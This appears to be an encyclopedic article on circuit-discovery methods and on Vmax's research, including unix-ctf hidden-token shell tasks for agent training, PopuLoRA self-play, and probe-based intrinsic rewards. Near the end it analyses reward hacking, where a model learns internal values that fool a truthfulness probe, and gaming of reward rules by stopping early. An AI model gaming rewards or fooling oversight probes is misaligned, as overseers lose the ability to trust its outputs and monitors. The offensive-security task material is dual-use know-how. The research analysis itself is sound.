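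Atkinson and Prakash reported that EAP matched the hand-found circuits for IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than better than ACDC did. But EAP's estimates poorly predicted the actual effects of patching. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections worked better than either method alone.

The estimate fails when the metric doesn't change at a steady rate. In the two-input example above, a small reduction in x or y from 1 leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero and EAP discards both connections, whereas ACDC would keep one. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. If x and y fall together from 1 to 0, the output starts to drop when they reach 0.5, and each connection gets half the credit.

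Edge pruning instead uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep, balancing a small circuit against accurate output. It therefore evaluates connections together, whereas EAP scores each one as if the others were intact. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), which combines the two approaches, states that edge pruning scales to CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 Small.

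### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that mostly does without hand-found circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark instead measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it takes corrupted values. Its faithfulness score is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component takes its corrupted value. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit −2 and a circuit 2.5, then f = 4.5/6 = 0.75. Since larger circuits usually do better, the benchmark tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and computes the area between f and 1. A score of 0 is best.

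| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | 0.20 |

The benchmark did not include ACDC. The closest method it included was exact patching, which measures the real effect of each connection but, unlike ACDC, restores each one before testing the next. Exact patching was the best method for IOI on GPT-2 Small, but it did badly on Qwen and took too long to run on the larger models. EAP-IG did best on average.

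That is surprising, because EAP and EAP-IG approximate exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggested two reasons: they had used fewer examples for exact patching to save time, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, since the learned mask accounts for many connections at once and still did not come first overall.

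The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so methods can be checked directly against it. On this model, a version of EAP-IG that averages over internal values scored an AUC of 0.81, while exact patching scored 0.28.

Even a perfect circuit shows only which components matter, so researchers still have to work out what those components compute. A second part of the benchmark tests methods for locating a particular quantity inside a network, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition. If a method has found the carried 1, replacing it should change the answer exactly as it would in written arithmetic. In Llama-3.1, the best method passed this test 65% of the time at its best layer.

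Researchers have since improved on the 2025 baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective approaches in a competition based on the benchmark combined several methods or filtered out components whose effect was unstable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced integrated gradients with a different gradient rule, RelP, which worked well on both connections between large components and individual neurons. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its importance scores through training, ranked first on the benchmark's public leaderboard in September 2026. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) addresses interactions between components, the problem that the two-input example illustrates. Its researchers used Claude and GPT models to debug code and run the experiments, which ACDC did not attempt to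 automate.

### Continued use of ACDC

ACDC has remained in use for small models, and some researchers have made it faster. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does so by reducing the precision of the model's arithmetic. Storing every number in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered the AUC on IOI from 0.98 to 0.53, because rounding erased the small changes that ACDC has to measure. Since ACDC tests only one connection at a time, PAHQ keeps the attention head at the source of that connection in 32 bits and most of the rest in 8. It also loads the next head's weights while the current calculation runs. These changes cut an IOI run on GPT-2 Small from 99 minutes to 21, with an AUC of 0.96. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that PAHQ makes somewhat larger models feasible but doesn't solve the problem for the largest.

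They also found that EAP scored 0.71 on IOI while ACDC scored 0.98, which contradicts the 2023 finding that EAP was better. Conmy and colleagues reported only 0.869 for ACDC on the same model and task. Differences this large between implementations make it hard to rank methods by their overlap with hand-found circuits.

The software is also dated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used ACDC on Pythia, a family of open models in which each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so neither feeds the other. The original code gave unusable results on these models, so the researchers switched to a newer library, AutoCircuit. Repeated runs with identical settings could still return slightly different circuits.

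*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview published in July, still uses ACDC to explain automated circuit discovery. Its claim that the algorithm rediscovered complete circuits for IOI and Greater-Than overstates the 2023 results. The IOI run that included only known heads found 9 of 26, and the Greater-Than run found 68 of 262 connections.

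## Training environments for language-model agents at Vmax

An RL environment consists of tasks, a simulated setting where an agent attempts them, and a rule for scoring the attempts. For a language-model agent, the setting might be a computer and the task to find something stored on it. Writing such tasks by hand is slow, and a model stops learning from a task once it succeeds every time. Vmax, which Mavor-Parker founded with Matthew Sargent, tries to automate task writing.

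### The company and his role

Sargent also has a doctorate in RL and had worked with Mavor-Parker on periodic activation functions. South Park Commons, a backer, dates the company to 2025 on its *Vmax* page. According to Standout, Vmax has raised $7.0 million and is at the seed stage.

Mavor-Parker is most likely Vmax's chief technology officer. Daytona, which supplies Vmax with computing infrastructure, calls him "Co-founder and CTO" in an undated customer case study. That matches one of the two titles in his Stackforce profile.

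Vmax changed how it described itself during 2026. In April, its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) advertised a job building custom environments and agents for customers. Vmax said then that its research fed a platform for converting data and evaluations into RL environments. By June, its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement for a researcher in RL algorithms described a lab developing "AI capable of open-ended learning", with systems meant to "exceed humans in all capacities". Open-ended learning means agents keep finding new tasks for themselves instead of working through a fixed set. The change was gradual, since Vmax's *Research Fellowship* advertisement on open-endedness still had the older wording in June. South Park Commons lists both aims, which are compatible because a system that writes its own tasks could serve both paying customers and open-ended research.

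Either aim requires a lot of computing, because the only way to find out whether a generated task works is to run it. Vmax's models were producing tasks faster than the company could check them, so it rented sandboxes (isolated, disposable computers) from Daytona. Daytona says Vmax can start more than 1,000 sandboxes in a minute and saved 30 days of engineering time.

### Generating tasks by hiding tokens

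*unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, May 2026) describes a generator of tasks for agents that work through a Unix shell, the text interface for giving commands to systems such as Linux. Mavor-Parker is the last of the six authors, all at Vmax, and one of three contacts for the paper. Each task hides a short token that the agent must find, a format taken from capture-the-flag contests in computer security.

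The researchers wanted to train what they call Unix competence, the ability to use features of the operating system, the shell or a file format that have no clean equivalent in ordinary programming. They argued that existing tests of shell agents mostly reward programming. In one of their tasks, the token is stored in an extended attribute, a label that Linux keeps separately from a file's contents. Opening the file shows only "nothing to see here", and searching the text of every file on the disk doesn't find the token. The agent has to know that such labels exist and look for them.

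The pipeline for producing these tasks has five steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 receives a target technique, hides a token in a fresh container (an isolated Linux system) and proposes a command to recover it.
2. A program searches the disk for the token in plain text and runs the recovery command. The attempt passes only if the search fails and the command works.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rewrites the attempt as two general scripts, one to hide any token in any directory and one to recover it.
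4. The program repeats both checks with a new token and a new directory. This catches scripts into which Haiku has copied the original token or location.
5. The program removes near-duplicates.

Of 750 attempts, 656 (87.5%) passed the first four steps. Removing near-duplicates left 441 pairs of scripts, which covered 155 techniques.

Bradway and colleagues compared unix-ctf with Endless Terminals, an earlier generator in which a model writes the entire container as well as the task. When they reproduced Endless Terminals, only 21 of 120 attempts gave a usable task. Of the rest, 13 failed while the model was writing the task, and 86 failed when the researchers built the container or validated its tests. Most of unix-ctf's advantage therefore comes from giving the model less to do, since Vmax supplies a working container. However, its tasks are less varied, because every one has to involve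 a hidden token.

The checks guarantee that a task is solvable and that a plain search fails, but not that the agent needs the intended Unix feature. In another published example, the file with the token has a modification date before 1970 and sits among ten decoys. An agent can find it without using the dates by opening all eleven files, because it contains encoded text and the others contain log entries. The library also includes simple ciphers and encodings that a few lines of Python can undo, which don't fit the researchers' own definition of Unix competence.

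Three language models from other companies rated the quality of the tasks, giving unix-ctf an average of 3.82 out of 5 and Endless Terminals 1.88. Some of the gap follows from the researchers' own marking scheme, which gave top marks for depth of knowledge only to tasks involving features such as extended attributes.

### Rewards and GRPO

Each training environment contains eight tokens, and its files can imitate a real machine such as a web server or a mail server. The agent has up to 18 turns. Its reward is

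r = 15 × tokens found − turns used − wrong answers.

An agent that finds three tokens in 15 turns and submits two wrong answers scores 45 − 15 − 2 = 28.

Bradway and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. In its standard form, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

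Each group here had eight attempts. Suppose four of them score 28, and the other four each find one token in 18 turns with one wrong answer, for a score of 15 − 18 − 1 = −4. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 16, so the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO therefore makes the weaker attempts less likely, even though each found a token.

The model learns nothing from a group if all eight attempts score the same. This would happen often with one token per container, because an untrained model would usually fail every time. Hiding eight tokens makes it more likely that the scores differ. To keep the tasks from becoming too easy, the system also drew them from a pool of 50 techniques and replaced 15 of those techniques after each batch, mainly the ones the model solved most often.

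Under this reward, an attempt that ends after two turns with nothing found scores −2, while one that finds a single token in 18 turns scores −3, so a weak model may score higher by stopping early. The researchers did not test other reward rules.

### Two training runs with different strengths

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, in two runs. Both used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Each run had 40 batches of 64 attempts. One run started from the original model, and the other started after brief supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained the model to imitate 492 successful attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5.

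They then tested the models on 15 techniques left out of the RL tasks, with 15 trials each, and on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a 2019 hacking contest.

| Model | Held-out techniques (225 trials) | InterCode-CTF (100 tasks) | Highest average reward in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 26 (11.6%) | 23 | – |
| GRPO from the original model | 62 (27.6%) | 32 | 1.45 |
| GRPO after SFT | 98 (43.6%) | 23 | 27.0 |

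The paper's abstract gives the two best results, 43.6% and 32 out of 100, in the same sentence, but they belong to different models. The model that earned far more reward in training did not improve overall on the outside test. Bradway and colleagues concluded that developers who want skills to transfer should test for transfer directly instead of relying on training reward.

They described the SFT stage as a way to teach the model the right command format, not new abilities. The evidence for that is weak. They reported no score for the model after SFT and before GRPO, so the contribution of each stage is unknown. They also did not say whether the 492 examples excluded the held-out techniques. One of the successful Haiku attempts they printed, which finds a token in a mailbox file, uses a technique from the held-out list. If similar examples were among the 492, the 43.6% result partly reflects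 imitation. The run without SFT avoids this problem and still more than doubled the original model's score.

Even that result shows transfer only to fairly similar cases. The compression format zstd is on the held-out list, but the library also includes the closely related formats gzip and xz, which are not held out.

InterCode-CTF is a harder test of transfer because other people wrote the tasks. The run without SFT solved 17 tasks that the original model had failed, and failed 8 that the original model had solved. If training had only shuffled which tasks the model solved, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The largest gain was in forensics, from 1 to 6 of the 15 tasks. This fits the purpose of unix-ctf, since forensics involves searching files for concealed data, but the numbers are small. Each run used one random seed, so a repeat might give a different ranking.

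A third test, InterCode-Bash, showed little. One of the three components of its score was zero for every model on every task, so no model could reach the stricter pass mark.

### Withholding the task library

Vmax did not release the 155 techniques with their scripts. Bradway and colleagues explained that each task teaches an agent to recover something concealed on a Unix machine, so the library can train offensive-security agents, which attack computer systems. Defenders who train against such agents can use the same skill. The researchers judged that releasing the scripts would make it easier for others to build equivalent training data for attackers. They also said the library was "already in active use" in offensive-security training but did not say who was using it.

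The decision therefore limits who has the library but does not prevent its use for this purpose. It probably offers modest protection, because the paper names all 155 techniques, gives six worked examples and describes the pipeline, and the models that produced the library were commercial products. A capable team could build something similar, though it would have to pay for the work. Withholding the scripts also makes it harder for outside researchers to check the training results.

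### Models that write tasks for each other

In a company post about the paper, Bradway and colleagues presented unix-ctf as part of a research agenda in which agents set their own tasks. But the model in training writes none of its tasks, and the library stays fixed once Claude has filled it. Vmax's other paper that month, *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the stated goal because its models write new problems for each other throughout training. It has the same six authors, with Mavor-Parker fifth.

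The problems involve short Python programs. A model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or complete a missing function from examples. Running the program shows whether the answer is right. In an earlier method, Absolute Zero Reasoner, a single model writes the problems and solves them. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a model this way, it increasingly wrote problems it could already solve. By training step 100, it was writing programs that only multiplied a number by three.

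PopuLoRA separates the two jobs. Four "teachers" write problems and four "students" solve them, each with its own LoRA adapter on the same underlying 7-billion-weight model. If a student solves a fraction ρ of its attempts at a problem, the teacher's reward is

1 − ρ if ρ > 0, and 0 if ρ = 0.

A teacher whose student succeeds in two of eight attempts gets 0.75. It gets nothing for an impossible problem and loses a point for a program that crashes or behaves randomly. Without these rules, a teacher could earn reward for difficulty that no student can learn to overcome, which is similar to the noisy TV problem. A teacher can still get 0.875 if its student can only guess and happens to be right once in eight attempts. Every ten steps, the system replaces the weakest teacher and the weakest student with altered copies or mixtures of stronger ones.

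The teachers' programs became longer and more complex during training, while the single model's became simpler. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the eight adapters averaged 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for the single model. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, they averaged 69.8%, compared with 59.4%, although the training had included only code.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues reported improvements on all seven of their mathematics tests, but their figures don't support this. The gains on the five tests they listed separately add up to 32.4 percentage points. Their overall averages, 38.2 and 34.1, differ by 4.1 points, which implies a total gain of about 28.7 across seven tests. The population must therefore have done worse on at least one of the other two.

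The case for using a whole population is also weaker than the main comparison suggests. One teacher and one student already beat the single model on most tests, and the researchers concluded that separating the roles was the main reason for the improvement. Each adapter received as much training as the single model, so the population received eight times as much in total. Sharing the underlying model kept the running time to 1.31 times as long. The researchers tried only one underlying model and one kind of problem.

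### Rewards from a model's internals

Both papers depend on a program that can check the answer, which many tasks lack. For those tasks, Vmax has proposed deriving rewards from the model's internal computations. Its *Research Fellowship* advertisement on mechanistic interpretability offers doctoral students and other early-career researchers three to six months of work on these intrinsic rewards. The project would combine Mavor-Parker's two earlier subjects, curiosity and interpretability.

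Vmax lists several possible techniques without settling on one. A simple version would use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values. Researchers would record these values while the model made statements already known to be true or false, and train the probe to tell the two apart. During RL, the reward could then be

r = r_task + βp,

where r_task is any reward from an outside check, p is the probe's estimate that the statement is true, and β sets its weight. With no outside check, p would be the whole reward.

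The failure modes that Vmax names are serious for this design. One is reward hacking, in which the model could learn to produce internal values that the probe scores highly without making more true statements. Another is that the probe might detect a spurious or non-causal feature, such as a confident tone, which often accompanies true statements but does not make them true. Activation patching, the technique that ACDC automates, could show whether the value the probe reads affects the model's answer. Vmax also names misspecified objectives and overfitting to narrow tests. It asks fellows to compare internal rewards with human-made checks, learned reward models and standard curiosity methods.

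Vmax reported no results in the advertisement, and neither of its May papers uses rewards of this kind. There is some evidence from elsewhere that the idea can work. In *Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Goodfire reported fewer hallucinations without unwanted effects on other behaviour, and found that the probe still worked as a monitor after training. This matters because a model that learned to fool the probe would make it useless for oversight.

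### His public statements

Mavor-Parker described Vmax's purpose most clearly in the Daytona case study, which is a supplier's marketing material. He said the company was working on "systems that can generate, validate, and optimize on their own objectives" and spoke of "a world where agents break through the limitations set by human training data". These remarks are attributed to him by name, unlike the aim to exceed humans "in all capacities", which comes from unsigned recruitment texts.

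None of the quotations concerns AI safety. A short biography in *Vmax*, a copy of the South Park Commons listing, describes his time at Redwood Research as "AI safety", which names his field but doesn't give his opinion of the risks. In his work at Vmax, he came closest to taking a position on AI safety with the decision to withhold the unix-ctf library, and he shares the reasoning for that decision with five co-authors.
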